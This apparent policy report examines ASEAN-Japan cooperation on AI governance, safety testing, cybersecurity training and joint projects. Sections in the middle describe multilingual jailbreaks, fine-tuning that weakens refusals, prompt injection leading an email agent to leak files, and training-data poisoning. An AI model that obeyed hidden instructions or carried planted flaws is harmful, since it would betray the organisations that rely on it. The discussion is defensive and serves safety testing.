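In Viet Nam, a missed tumour could clearly cause "significant harm" to health, the law's general test for high risk. But LuatVietnam's *Decision 33/2026/QD-TTg List of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) has only two healthcare entries, both for robots that take part in surgery or treatment, so it doesn't cover the X-ray program. The program probably isn't medium-risk either, because the doctor knows it is AI, so it would fall into the lowest class. A chatbot that discussed symptoms with patients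 might be medium-risk, because they could mistake it for a nurse.

Diagnosis tools were probably left off the list because a doctor makes the final decision. Viet An Law, a Vietnamese law firm, lists the degree of automation and the capacity for human supervision among the official criteria for high risk. Leaving them off assumes that doctors check the program's work. A radiologist with two hundred scans to read in a day may come to accept whatever the program marks, and may not check for tumours it missed.

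Even if Viet Nam's AI law classed the program as low-risk, the program would still be regulated. The law calls for stricter risk management in healthcare, including reliability in real conditions, and lets ministries write detailed rules for their own sectors. Viet Nam also has separate rules for medical devices, which cover diagnostic software and sort devices into four classes.

Japan's AI promotion law would not require an assessment of an AI program that helps to diagnose disease. But under the country's law on medicines and medical devices, such software counts as a device, and higher-risk products need approval before sale. An AI program that analyses images from inside the bowel went through this process in 2018. The health ministry made clear that year that the doctor remains responsible for the final diagnosis.

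For this product, the main hurdle in both countries is the law on medical devices, and it matters little that Viet Nam's AI law is strict and Japan's is mild. The difference matters much more for a surgical robot. Viet Nam's AI law would require a conformity assessment, although the provider could carry it out itself. The hospital would also have to compensate an injured patient even if everyone had followed the rules, and could then try to recover the money from the provider or developer. Japan's AI law contains nothing similar. Officials who compared only the two countries' AI laws would miss some of the rules that matter most to patients and companies.

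### Who are the voluntary guidelines for?

The joint statement names four voluntary documents, which differ in their intended readers.

The Hiroshima Code of Conduct, which the G7 published in October 2023, lists eleven actions for organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems. These include looking for risks before and after release, publishing what their systems can and cannot do, sharing information about incidents, and protecting their models against theft. The G7 also agreed broader principles for everyone who works with AI, but the code is mainly relevant to companies such as OpenAI, Google and a few large Japanese firms.

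ASEAN's first guide, from February 2024, is for the much larger group of organisations that design or use conventional AI, such as a bank that scores loan applications. It has seven principles, including transparency, fairness and human-centricity, and advice on applying them. A company is supposed to decide how closely a human should supervise a system based on how likely it is to cause harm and how severe the harm would be. A program that recommends films can run by itself, while one that recommends medical treatment should leave the decision to a person. This approach is also risk-based, but the company assesses the risk itself and nobody checks the assessment.

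The expanded ASEAN guide of January 2025 covers generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. It is written largely for governments. It describes risks such as deepfakes, false answers and leaks of confidential information, and recommends policies under nine headings. These headings closely follow Singapore's 2024 framework.

Japan's AI Guidelines for Business, which two ministries first issued in April 2024, have the widest coverage. They divide companies into developers, providers and business users, much as Viet Nam's law does, and give each group its own advice. Under the guidelines, developers of advanced AI should also follow the Hiroshima principles.

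These differences matter because few organisations in Southeast Asia develop advanced AI, while many use it. Comparing the Hiroshima Code with ASEAN's first guide would reveal many gaps, because the Code is for makers of the largest models, while the guide is for businesses such as banks and shops. Japan's business guidelines are closer to the first guide, which may be why the ministers included them in paragraph 3.

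### What mapping means

To map one set of guidelines onto another, officials take each item in the first document, find the passage in the second that covers the same subject, and record whether the two match fully, partly or not at all. In 2023 Singapore, an ASEAN member, and the United States published a comparison of this kind, known as a crosswalk, between AI Verify and the American framework for managing AI risks. Japan and the United States published one for Japan's business guidelines in 2024.

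Action 7 of the Hiroshima Code is a good example because the expanded ASEAN guide also has a section on provenance, or how people can find out where content came from and whether AI made it. The last column shows the matching article of Viet Nam's law.

| | Hiroshima Code, action 7 | Expanded ASEAN guide, content provenance | Viet Nam's law, Article 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who should act | Developers of advanced AI | Mainly governments, together with developers and publishers | Providers and deployers |
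| What they should do | Use watermarks or similar methods where technically feasible; give people tools to check content | Support watermarks and digital records of origin; agree which edits need a label; educate the public | Put machine-readable marks on AI audio, images and video; visibly label deepfakes |
| Legal force | Voluntary | Voluntary | Binding |

The two voluntary texts recommend similar technology. A developer that puts an invisible watermark in every image its model produces is doing what both recommend. The texts differ mostly in who should act. The code covers what developers should build, while the ASEAN guide also recommends that governments work with the publishers and platforms that show the images to the public. A watermark is useless to a newspaper reader if the newspaper's website removes it or never displays it. Even if a developer follows action 7 completely, half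 of the ASEAN section is left for others to carry out.

Under the code, the information attached to the content should identify the service or model that made it, but need not identify the user. This protects the privacy of someone who makes a satirical picture of a politician, but also makes it harder to trace a fraudster who uses the same model to imitate a voice.

A mapping of these passages would save some work for the developer, who could reuse the description of its watermark when an ASEAN customer asks how it follows the regional guide. That might not be enough in Viet Nam, where the law requires marks that follow the government's own regulations, so a watermark that only the developer's software can read might not comply. The company that publishes a deepfake must also add a visible label, whether or not the developer has watermarked it.

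Mapping guidelines falls short of the interoperability that the ministers want, because a regulator or customer still has to accept the evidence of compliance. Article 32 of Viet Nam's law encourages international cooperation on recognising the results of conformity assessments. Japan and Viet Nam could agree, for instance, that Viet Nam will accept test results from approved Japanese laboratories. This would help exporters far more than a table comparing guidelines, but it would require a separate agreement and much closer study of how each side tests.

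The documents from Hanoi are inconsistent about how many comparisons officials will make. In paragraph 3 of their statement, ASEAN and Japan promise to relate the Hiroshima Code and Japan's business guidelines to both ASEAN guides, which makes four comparisons. Paragraph 6 mentions only one, between the code and the expanded guide. The Work Plan 2026 of the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications also includes only one, between the code and the first guide. The comparison in paragraph 6 would be the easiest to complete, since both documents cover generative AI.

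All of this was still unfinished in January 2026. The ministers described the mapping as part of "ongoing collaboration", and the Work Plan 2025 had included it a year earlier. It is unclear whether either side has published the result since. The code has eleven actions and the expanded guide has nine policy headings, so a small team could draft a comparison in a few weeks, but getting eleven ASEAN governments to approve it by consensus could take much longer.

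### The Friends Group and the OECD's reports

Japan also promotes the Hiroshima Process through the Friends Group, which began with 49 countries and regions in May 2024 and had 60 by the end of 2025, including every ASEAN member except Myanmar and Timor-Leste. The ministry describes the members as countries that "share the spirit" of the process. Governments can join without passing a law or making their companies follow the code, so membership is a poor guide to a country's rules. Viet Nam and Singapore, for example, both belong but regulate AI very differently.

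The group met in person in Tokyo in March 2026. Under the Work Plan, ASEAN countries were to exchange views there and learn more about the Hiroshima Process, and the plan did not schedule any decisions.

A reporting framework run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, produces more public information than any other part of the process. The OECD opened it in February 2025. A company that follows the Hiroshima Code answers a seven-part questionnaire on subjects such as how it identifies risks, secures its models, handles incidents and marks AI-generated content, and the OECD publishes the answers. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic were among the first to take part, along with Japanese companies including NTT, NEC and Fujitsu.

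These reports let a ministry in Vientiane or Phnom Penh compare how several developers claim to test their models, even if it has no power to question them. But the companies write the reports themselves, and the OECD does not check whether they are true. A company can also describe its procedures at length without revealing how often they failed. A ministry can therefore use the reports to find companies that have no policy on a subject, but they are much less useful for finding companies that ignore their own policies.

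Japan has used the OECD to reach the region in other ways. Japan supported two events for Southeast Asia in 2025, according to *A dynamic dialogue with Southeast Asia*, an article on the OECD's website. At a meeting in Tokyo in May, the OECD presented the reporting framework to officials and experts from the region. In Bangkok in August, 20 senior policymakers and experts from the region helped design a toolkit that governments can use to find gaps in their AI policies and look up what others have tried. Indonesia and Thailand have a particular reason to take an interest because both are applying to join the OECD.

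### The Digital Economy Framework Agreement

Unlike the guidelines, the Digital Economy Framework Agreement is legally binding. ASEAN's members negotiated it from September 2023 to May 2026 and signed it in November. Japan is not a party to it.

The agreement is mostly about trade, and AI is a small part of it. In its statement at the end of the talks, ASEAN (2026) mentioned AI once, as an example of "emerging technologies", in a list that also included electronic payments, digital identity and competition policy. Singapore's trade ministry gave AI more prominence, saying that the agreement "breaks new ground" by covering AI, financial technology and the protection of source code, according to Abu Hassan (2026) in *ASEAN Set To Sign Digital Economy Agreement In November*. Neither description mentions a duty for AI developers, a class of high-risk systems or a ban on any use of AI.

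A binding agreement can contain very soft promises, and earlier digital trade agreements have usually made only soft promises about AI. In 2020, for example, Singapore, Chile and New Zealand signed an agreement that commits them only to "endeavour" to promote ethical frameworks for AI. A government could hardly break that promise unless it did nothing. Before the ASEAN text was final, Japan's trade promotion body JETRO expected it to include provisions on AI governance and "cooperation frameworks" for emerging technologies, which suggests similarly soft promises.

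The part on source code could affect AI more than the part on AI itself. Such clauses usually prevent a government from demanding a foreign product's source code before the product can be sold. They protect trade secrets, but they can also make it harder for a regulator to find out why a system treats people unfairly. Viet Nam seems to have tried to avoid a conflict in its AI law, which requires companies to explain in general terms how a high-risk system works, but not to hand over source code, detailed algorithms or the model's parameters. Inspectors can still demand activity logs and training data, which are often more useful than code for investigating an AI model.

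Countries that are ready can start a project under the agreement, and others can join later. Gan Kim Yong, Singapore's deputy prime minister, told Cepeda that ASEAN would therefore not have to move at the pace of its slowest member. He suggested starting with digital payments, digital identities for businesses and electronic trade documents, but did not include AI among the first projects.

Before the agreement was complete, *Harnessing AI for ASEAN’s Future*, a policy brief from ERIA, a research institute that works with ASEAN, proposed that it include commitments on AI. The brief argued that the region's approach was fragmented, since only six ASEAN members had explicit AI strategies. The final agreement covers AI but does not appear to give those members common AI rules. For now, the ASEAN guides are the closest thing the region has to such rules.

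### Can voluntary rules work?

The main argument for voluntary rules is that ASEAN's members have very different resources. Singapore has specialists who can examine an AI system, while Laos and Timor-Leste have very few. A law like Viet Nam's needs officials to read notices, inspectors to visit companies and independent bodies to carry out assessments. If a country passes such a law without them, honest companies do the paperwork and others ignore it.

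Viet Nam's experience supports this argument. The law took effect on 1 March 2026, but *Classification criteria for high and medium risk AI*, from Digital Policy Alert, records that the decree explaining how to classify systems followed only on 1 May. The list of high-risk systems followed in August. Companies are supposed to send their notices through a national website, but it had not opened when Tilleke & Gibbins reviewed the decree, and the government had announced no formal alternative. Cambodia or Laos would probably need longer than Viet Nam, which has about 100 million people and a strong central government.

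Guidelines are also easier to revise. ASEAN published its guide to generative AI less than a year after its first AI guide, without needing approval from any national parliament. Turobov (2025) argues in *ASEAN's AI 'Third Way' is a masterclass in geopolitical strategy* that ASEAN's patience is a source of power. In his view, ASEAN watched others regulate and learned from their mistakes, and by working with both the United States and China it became a place where competing approaches can meet.

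He bases his argument on 85 policy documents and public statements from 2017 to 2024. They show that ASEAN avoided the language of an AI race and dealt with both powers, but not whether the guide led any company to test a system more carefully. The documents also come from the governments whose strategy he is judging, and governments tend to present their own delays as deliberate.

The guides do not seem to have been enough. At the Bangkok workshop, held a year and a half after ASEAN published the first guide, participants still listed "weak governance frameworks" among the region's problems. Viet Nam had endorsed both guides but decided it also needed a law, and looked to Europe for much of the design. Companies can choose whether to follow voluntary rules, so the ASEAN guide may influence a bank that worries about its reputation but will not stop a company from selling voice-cloning software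 to fraudsters.

Voluntary rules are therefore easier to justify at an early stage, when a government lacks the staff to enforce a law. They also give officials and companies common terms, so that "deployer" or "high risk" means roughly the same thing in Bangkok as in Tokyo. They are a poor substitute for law where an AI system can deny someone a loan or injure a patient, because the person harmed cannot demand compensation for a breach of voluntary guidelines.

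Governments can also give voluntary rules some force without passing an AI law. A health ministry could buy diagnosis tools only from companies that have published a report under the OECD framework, or a bank regulator could ask lenders to explain where they depart from the ASEAN guide. With such requirements in place, a Japanese supplier could use the mapping to answer an ASEAN buyer's questions. The Hanoi statement does not call for these requirements.

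## How would AI systems be tested for safety and protected from attack?

When an AI law or guideline calls for a safety check, someone has to carry it out in the languages people use. In paragraphs 3, 6 and 7 of the joint statement, ASEAN and Japan promise to do this work mainly through ASEAN's own channels: the Working Group on AI Governance (WG-AI), the ASEAN AI Safety Network and the ASEAN Programme on AI Governance and Safety Testing.

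The WG-AI, formed in about 2024, is a group of officials from the member countries. It can agree on a test, but a university, company or national institute has to run it.

Malaysia promoted the AI Safety Network while it chaired ASEAN in 2025, and ASEAN's leaders backed it that October. Japan's promise in paragraph 7 concerns the network's Partnership Programme, which focuses on training.

In the Work Plan 2026, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications presents the testing programme as a way for Japan to support the WG-AI's work on safety benchmarks and evaluation methods. Like the plan's other AI entries, the programme has no budget. The plan also does not specify which models or languages the programme would test, and the two Hanoi documents do not give staff numbers for the working group or the network.

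Japan opened an AI safety institute in February 2024, and Singapore has one at Nanyang Technological University. Both countries were among the ten founding members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024, and Singapore was the only founder from ASEAN. Much of the practical experience that ASEAN's bodies could draw on therefore comes from tests that these two countries helped to organise.

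### What does a safety benchmark measure?

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of requests with rules for judging the answers. Some requests are for something harmful, such as a stranger's private details or help with fraud. Testers give the model each request, and a person or another model marks the answer as safe or unsafe. The main result is usually the share of unsafe answers.

A good benchmark also contains harmless requests that look dangerous, such as a nurse's question about a fatal dose. Without them, a model could get a perfect score by refusing everything.

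Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 10 of 200 harmful requests in English and 16 of 200 in Khmer. The rates are 5 and 8 per cent, but the difference could easily be due to chance. If the two sets of requests are separate samples, a tester needs about 1,000 requests in each language to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of this size.

The marking can also create a gap that doesn't exist. Imagine that 5 per cent of a model's answers are unsafe in both languages and that another model does the marking:

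| | English | Khmer |
|---|---|---|
| True share of unsafe answers | 5% | 5% |
| Unsafe answers that the marker catches | 95% | 80% |
| Safe answers that it wrongly marks as unsafe | 1% | 5% |
| Share of unsafe answers that the test reports | 5.7% | 8.8% |

The numbers are invented, but the problem is realistic, because automatic markers are usually less reliable in languages with little training data. Native speakers need to check at least a sample of the marks before anyone concludes that the model itself is less safe in Khmer.

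### Why can a model refuse in English and comply in another language?

A model learns most of its facts and skills in the first stage of training, from text in many languages. Developers later train it to refuse harmful requests, using a much smaller set of examples and human judgements, and they have tended to write more of these in English than in any other language. The refusals carry over to other languages to some extent because the model represents the same idea similarly in each. In a language it handles less well, the model may interpret a request accurately enough to answer it but fail to connect it with the examples it was trained to refuse. Many companies add a separate filter for dangerous requests and answers, which can have the same weakness.

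Deng and colleagues found in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023) that ChatGPT and GPT-4 were about three times as likely to give harmful answers in languages with little data, including Javanese, as in languages with plenty, including Vietnamese. Newer models have since replaced both, and the gap may now be smaller.

A very weak model can look safe in a test. If it cannot write coherent Lao, its answer to a dangerous request is useless to a criminal, and a grader may count the answer as harmless. When developers improve the model's Lao, they also make its harmful answers more useful. Japan's offer to help build models for national languages therefore creates a need for testing.

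Further training can also weaken refusals the original model learned. Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that this can happen even when all the new training examples are harmless. A Khmer team that starts from Llama or Qwen therefore cannot assume that the original developer's safeguards still work. It would have to repeat the safety tests in Khmer and English after training, and add Khmer examples of refusals if the results were poor.

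### Two tests with Asian languages

In late 2024 Singapore's media and technology regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, and the American non-profit Humane Intelligence held a "red-teaming" challenge, in which people try to make a model misbehave. The participants came from nine Asian countries, including Japan and five ASEAN members: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Viet Nam. Fifty-four people, including experts in language and culture, took part in Singapore, and more than 300 joined online. They tested SEA-LION, Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama and Cohere's Aya.

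The challenge was about bias, such as stereotypes of women or of an ethnic group. The organisers reported in February 2025 that about 69 per cent of the successful attempts used prompts in regional languages and about 31 per cent used English. These shares partly reflect how often people tried each language, so they do not show that a model was twice as likely to fail outside English. About 86 per cent of the successful attempts took only one message, so ordinary users could run into the same bias without trying.

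Gender stereotypes were the most common type, at about 26 per cent of the successes. The challenge was useful mainly for its examples, because someone in Jakarta can recognise insulting remarks about an Indonesian ethnic group that a test writer in California might miss. But volunteers choose their own prompts, so another group could get quite different numbers from the same models.

The second test used a fixed set of prompts. Singapore's institute led it for the international network, with Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The results came out in June 2025. The testers translated more than 6,000 prompts and put them to two open-weight models in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property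 and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Both a language model and human readers marked the answers.

The safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker in languages other than English, to a degree that depended on the language and the type of harm. The human readers and the automatic marker disagreed more in some languages than in others. Literal translation also caused problems, because a request that sounds natural in English may make little sense in another country.

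This compared languages better than the red-teaming challenge did, but it was still small for that purpose. If the testers spread the prompts evenly, each language had roughly 130 for each type of harm. With a true failure rate of 20 per cent, chance alone could move the measured rate by about 7 percentage points in either direction. The two models are also at least a year and a half old.

For ASEAN, the larger gap is in the languages tested. Malay was the only one of the ten that originated in Southeast Asia, so the test did not cover Burmese, Khmer or Lao.

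### What would a test for the whole region need?

The testing programme could reuse the international network's prompts and add the missing languages. Computing would cost a government very little. If a model answered 1,000 requests in each of ten languages, at 500 tokens per answer, it would write 5 million tokens. That would cost 10 dollars at the illustrative price of 2 dollars per million tokens. Languages with a high tokenisation premium would cost more, but even ten times as much would be only 100 dollars.

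Reading the answers costs the most. If two native speakers each spend three minutes on every one of the 10,000 answers, they need 1,000 hours in total for one model, and developers release new models every few months. An automatic marker could handle the clear cases, while people read the doubtful ones and a random sample. Somebody also has to translate the requests, train the readers and keep part of the test secret so that developers can't train their models on it.

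Japan can help with testing methods, because its safety institute has published guides to evaluation and red-teaming and took part in the ten-language test. But it can supply few people who read Lao or Khmer. Paying for such readers in Vientiane and Phnom Penh would probably help the programme more than buying extra computers in Tokyo.

The governments would also have to agree on what counts as unsafe. Most can accept that a model should not help with fraud or publish someone's home address, but political speech is much harder to agree on. Thailand punishes insults to the monarchy with up to 15 years in prison, and Viet Nam punishes propaganda against the state. If a regional benchmark marked such content as unsafe, a model could raise its safety score by refusing to discuss a king or a ruling party. The ministers' promise of AI that respects national "values" would allow this. A common test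 limited to fraud, violence, privacy and similar harms would avoid much of the problem. Each country could publish any additional tests separately, so that outsiders could see which answers those tests reward.

### Attacks on AI systems, and attacks that use them

A safety benchmark mostly shows how a model responds to its own user. It is weaker evidence of what happens when an outsider attacks the system.

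One common attack hides instructions in material that the AI reads. Suppose a ministry uses an AI agent to sort its email and draft replies. An attacker sends a message containing text that the agent mistakes for an order from the ministry, and the agent forwards confidential files. Training the model to ignore such text helps but does not always work. The ministry also needs to limit which files the agent can open and have an official approve anything it sends outside the ministry.

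Attackers can also plant text in the material a model learns from. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 planted documents could give a model a hidden flaw, almost regardless of the model's size or the amount of other text. The flaw in their experiment only made the model write gibberish, but the finding is a warning for teams working in languages with little text. A team short of Khmer text, for example, will be tempted to accept almost every Khmer page it can find. It should instead record where each page came from and be suspicious of large batches from unknown sites.

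Other attackers use AI against ordinary software. An AI system that can find flaws in a hospital's server can help criminals break in unless the hospital's staff use it to find and fix the flaws first. Countries with old systems and few engineers are at a disadvantage because they may be slow to install published fixes.

The Japanese government has become more concerned about this last danger in 2026. In June it published a draft revision of its national AI plan, only about six months after adopting it. According to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*, the draft emphasised the growing risk of cyberattacks that exploit AI, with models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind, and called for more cooperation with foreign agencies and AI developers. *Japan Unveils Cybersecurity Package to Combat AI-Assisted Attacks* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that in November Japan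 announced a $63 million package that includes a team that will use AI to test for vulnerabilities, better intelligence on threats and faster responses to incidents.

Japanese and ASEAN officials have held a cybersecurity policy meeting about once a year since February 2009. For 2026 they planned online and tabletop exercises, workshops on protecting critical infrastructure such as power grids, and improvements to a scheme for notifying each other of threats. Japan and ASEAN also share a cybersecurity training centre in Bangkok.

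The nineteenth policy meeting took place in Bangkok on 27 and 28 October 2026. Officials reviewed eight areas of cooperation and agreed to involve the private sector more closely, according to 日本時事新聞's *日ASEANサイバー政策会議、バンコクで19回目 演習など8分野の協力継続* (2026), a Japanese news report. This regular work is better evidence of practical cooperation on security than the general sentence on "cyber-resilience" in paragraph 15 of the joint statement.

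### The partnership announced in Manila

Three weeks later, on 17 November 2026, Prime Minister Takaichi met the ASEAN leaders in Manila for the 29th ASEAN-Japan Summit. In her opening remarks she presented a new Japan-ASEAN AI Safety and Security Partnership. 日本時事新聞, drawing on the summary by the Prime Minister's Office, reported her as saying that the rapid development of AI is creating new weaknesses and that Japan will use the partnership to work with ASEAN on solutions to urgent problems.

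EconoTimes' *Japan and ASEAN Adopt Economic Resilience Statement at Manila Summit* (2026) uses the phrase "emerging AI vulnerabilities" but does not define it. It could mean weaknesses in AI systems, such as the hidden instructions described above, or weaknesses in other software that AI makes easier to find. Japan's June draft and November package both concern attacks that use AI, and Japan announced the package only about a week before the summit. Takaichi therefore probably had at least the second meaning in mind. The word "safety" in the partnership's name suggests she did not want to exclude the first.

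The Japanese name in the 日本時事新聞 report contains *anzen hoshō*, the usual term for national security. The newspaper translated Takaichi's remarks from the office's English summary, so this may not be the official name. But in the Japanese outline of the Co-Creation Initiative, 外務省・総務省・経済産業省's *日ASEAN・AI共創イニシアティブ* (2025), three ministries had already called AI an important diplomatic issue directly linked to national security. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's English outline refers more mildly to "concerns and risks associated with AI".

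The partnership is narrower than the January agreement, and the public description of it is much shorter.

| | Joint statement, January 2026 | Partnership, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Level | Digital ministers | National leaders |
| Subject | Models, laws, training, safety testing, data and cybersecurity | New vulnerabilities connected with AI |
| Promise | Sixteen paragraphs of commitments | To look for solutions together |
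| ASEAN bodies involved | WG-AI, AI Safety Network, testing programme | None named in the summit reports |

Neither report of the summit lists participating agencies or gives a budget or first task for the partnership. The leaders also adopted a joint statement on economic resilience, which might contain more detail, but the summary from the Prime Minister's Office does not reproduce its clauses. The meeting lasted about an hour and also covered energy, critical minerals, the South China Sea, North Korea and Myanmar, so the leaders can't have discussed AI in much detail.

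The partnership seems to be separate from the Co-Creation Initiative, which Takaichi reported on in another part of her remarks, under the economic pillar of the 2023 vision. The summary records that ASEAN countries praised the initiative and the FOIP Digital Corridor by name, but it doesn't mention praise for the new partnership. That may only be because the partnership was new.

Leaders can bring in ministries that digital ministers do not control, including those for defence and policing. This could make the partnership more useful against serious attacks, but it could also shift the work towards state security and away from the everyday harms that a language benchmark measures, such as a chatbot that helps a fraudster in Khmer but refuses in English.

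The yearly cybersecurity meeting already covers much of what such a partnership might do, including exercises and threat warnings. Japan could add something new by having its AI testing team look for flaws in software that ASEAN governments use, and by warning those governments privately before anyone publishes the flaws. The governments would then need engineers who can install fixes quickly.

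## Who will be trained, what will be built jointly, and who pays?

Japan and ASEAN already train some of these engineers in Bangkok, at the ASEAN-Japan Cybersecurity Capacity Building Centre (AJCCBC), which opened in September 2018. Most of its courses last five days and take about twenty people.

In the standard course, which the Japanese research institute NICT developed, participants work through a simulated attack on an organisation's network. According to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Opening Ceremony of the New Facility* (2025), the version introduced in August 2025 simulates a ransomware attack, in which criminals encrypt an organisation's files and demand money to unlock them. Other courses teach forensics (reconstructing what an intruder did) and the analysis of malicious software.

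The trainees are mainly government officials and staff of critical services such as power companies. In December 2025 and March 2026, Japanese security companies helped run exercises at the ASEAN‑Japan Cybersecurity Capacity Building Centre for the first time (Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, *Implementation of Public-Private Cybersecurity Exercises at the ASEAN‑Japan Cybersecurity Capacity Building Centre*, 2026). The ministry plans more of these exercises.

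By February 2026 the centre had welcomed more than 3,000 "professionals and enthusiasts" to its events, according to AJCCBC's *Sixth Joint Coordinating Committee (JCC) Meeting* (2026). Probably far fewer had taken a full course. AJCCBC (2026) lists 20 to 24 participants for each technical course from February to August 2026, and lists the February course as the 41st. If earlier courses were about the same size, the centre had trained around 900 people by then.

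The official targets are closer to that scale. Japan's aid agency, JICA, has supported the centre since March 2023. In its appraisal of the project, it set a target of 480 trainees in four years, or about a dozen a year from each ASEAN country. That would make little difference to Singapore, which ranked fourth in a 2020 global cybersecurity index cited in the appraisal. It could matter more in Laos and Cambodia, which ranked 131st and 132nd, especially if the trainees then teach their colleagues. The centre has also run courses for trainers.

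These targets measure attendance, which is a weak guide to whether a ministry can stop an attack. JICA plans a fuller evaluation in about 2030, three years after the project ends. By then, the planned successor project would be more than halfway through.

So far, AI has mostly been a topic of discussion at AJCCBC. Threats that use AI were discussed at a July 2026 course for 24 people from nine ASEAN countries and the ASEAN Secretariat, but the centre reported that the exercises still covered investigating incidents and analysing malicious software.

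### Will there be a gap in 2027?

JICA's current support ends in February 2027. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications has provisionally scheduled the successor project for June 2027 to May 2031, which would leave three months without a Japanese project at the centre.

The successor would continue the exercises and the competitions for young people. It would add training in AI security, development and governance, along with staff exchanges and workshops with companies and universities. Small businesses and startups could also take part.

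The Work Plan 2026 set out these steps towards approval:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| January 2026 | Japan presents the plan to ASEAN's digital ministers and officials |
| June 2026 | Japan submits the project; ASEAN countries' permanent representatives approve it |
| January 2027 | Japan reports the approval to the ministers |
| February 2027 (tentative) | The two sides conclude the agreement documents |
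| June 2027 (tentative) | The project begins |

As of early December 2026, there is no public record of the approval due in June or of a final budget. ASEAN may have approved the project without announcing it. Japan is supposed to report the result at the ministers' meeting in Brunei in January 2027, which should make this clear.

A three-month gap would not necessarily close the centre, because Thailand provides the premises and local staff, and other partners also run courses there. *Operational Technology and Cloud Security Training for ASEAN Countries*, a notice from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), describes training that an EU-funded project held there in January 2026 on cloud services and industrial control systems. At the usual rate of about six exercises a year, the centre might miss one or two Japanese courses.

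A longer delay would matter more for AI, because the successor is the only AI training in the Work Plan with dates and a description of participants. If it is delayed, no scheduled project would fulfill the promise in paragraph 9 of the joint statement to extend cybersecurity training to AI.

The new courses also need realistic aims. An official who already understands networks could learn in five days how to protect an AI agent against hidden instructions, but that is too little time for anyone to become an AI developer.

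### How many young AI developers?

ASEAN and Japan also promised in paragraph 9 to help train young AI developers. The Work Plan repeats the promise and says that Japan will use "existing assets", without naming them. Neither document specifies how many people will be trained, a curriculum or a date. The Japanese Foreign Ministry's outline of the Co-Creation Initiative adds job matching but sets no target either.

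The only large training figure dates from May 2024, when Prime Minister Kishida promised to train 100,000 highly skilled people in AI and semiconductors over five years. The Hanoi documents do not mention this promise, so it is unclear whether the Japanese government still tracks progress towards it. Because the figure combines both fields, it is a poor target for AI developers alone.

Kishida's promise of 100,000 trainees requires 20,000 a year. By comparison, a Japanese programme for engineers helped more than 1,400 people earn master's degrees and doctorates between 2003 and 2023, through a network that now links 26 universities in ASEAN with 18 in Japan (JICA, 2026). That is about 70 people a year, so Japan could reach 100,000 only by counting much shorter training.

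The ASEAN Foundation's AI Ready ASEAN programme has reached more than 11 million people, and its next phase aims to reach about 1.7 million students by the end of 2028, according to Gadgets Magazine's *AI READY ASEAN REACHES 11 MILLION PEOPLE AND LAUNCHES ITS NEXT PHASE* (2026). The programme offers short training in the basics of AI, such as how to use it sensibly, whereas the engineers for a Khmer model would need months or years of supervised work.

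The cybersecurity centre's yearly contest, the Cyber SEA Game, might be one of the "existing assets". Teams of students and young engineers from the ASEAN countries solve security puzzles to find hidden text. Japan could add an AI round in which teams attack and repair a small language model. This would be a cheap way to find talented people. They would still need jobs or university places, so the lack of a job-matching plan matters.

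### What have Japan and ASEAN built together?

The ministers' promise to "co-create" AI solutions has no project list, but several older projects show how such work is done.

The most concrete project is in Thailand, where the Japanese consumer goods company Kao is developing an AI model to predict the spread of mosquito-borne viruses, including dengue. Its researchers travel around the country catching mosquitoes, according to Tuoi Tre News. A Japanese government programme for digital projects in ASEAN selected the work in 2022, more than three years before the Hanoi meeting.

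Health officials could use a model like this to decide where to spray or to warn residents before an outbreak. To show that it works, Kao would have to compare its predictions with the cases that doctors later record. Its predictions would also have to be more accurate than a simple forecast based on rainfall and last year's cases, because dengue is seasonal and even a crude forecast is often right. Tuoi Tre News reports no such results, so the project is better evidence of a working method than of a public health benefit.

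The method has an advantage over much of the language work because Kao started with a local problem in Thailand and collected new data there. But as with Khmer text, Thailand's long-term benefit depends on who keeps the data.

Another Japanese company, Kokopelli, launched a service in June 2025 that matches small Japanese and Thai firms. The firms negotiate in a chat with automatic translation, and human coordinators help when local business practices differ. Japan's economy ministry and Thailand's office for small businesses supported the service. It is closer to an ordinary commercial product than to joint research, and the useful measure of its success would be how many matched firms sign contracts.

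Researchers cooperate more regularly through ASEAN IVO, a network that NICT and institutes in the region set up in February 2015. By December 2025 it had 107 member institutions in ten ASEAN countries. Members meet at a forum each year to present social problems and ideas for solving them with information technology. Teams from several countries then submit proposals, and reviewers choose which to support. The chosen teams do joint research, test the results in the field and send researchers to one another's institutes.

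The network had supported 52 projects by the 2025 fiscal year, or about five a year. That is few for 107 institutions, and most members are probably not in a funded project at any given time. In the same year, the network began piloting second-phase projects, with three so far. These could help with a common problem in research cooperation, where a prototype works in a trial but nobody pays to maintain it.

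The 52 ASEAN IVO projects are not all AI projects, because the network covers information technology in general, including its use in farming, disaster prevention and health. For 2026 the network planned to accept proposals from Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar to raise the level of research across the region. It could be well suited to work on the Khmer, Lao and Burmese languages, since it already has a review process and partners in those countries.

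Japan also pays for joint research through the Asia-Pacific Telecommunity, a regional telecommunications body. The projects planned for 2026 include a monitoring system for poultry farms in Malaysia, and communications networks and remote care for mothers and newborns in island and mountain areas of the Philippines. The Work Plan does not describe either as an AI project, but they could produce the data and connections that a later AI tool would need.

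JICA has a different role in the Co-Creation Initiative, which proposes to solve problems through the agency's partnerships with private companies. In these partnerships, a company typically proposes a product for a problem in a developing country, and JICA supports a study or trial to see whether it would work there. The initiative names no AI product, country or company. The arrangement suits firms that want to enter a new market, but it can favour problems that a Japanese company already has a product for.

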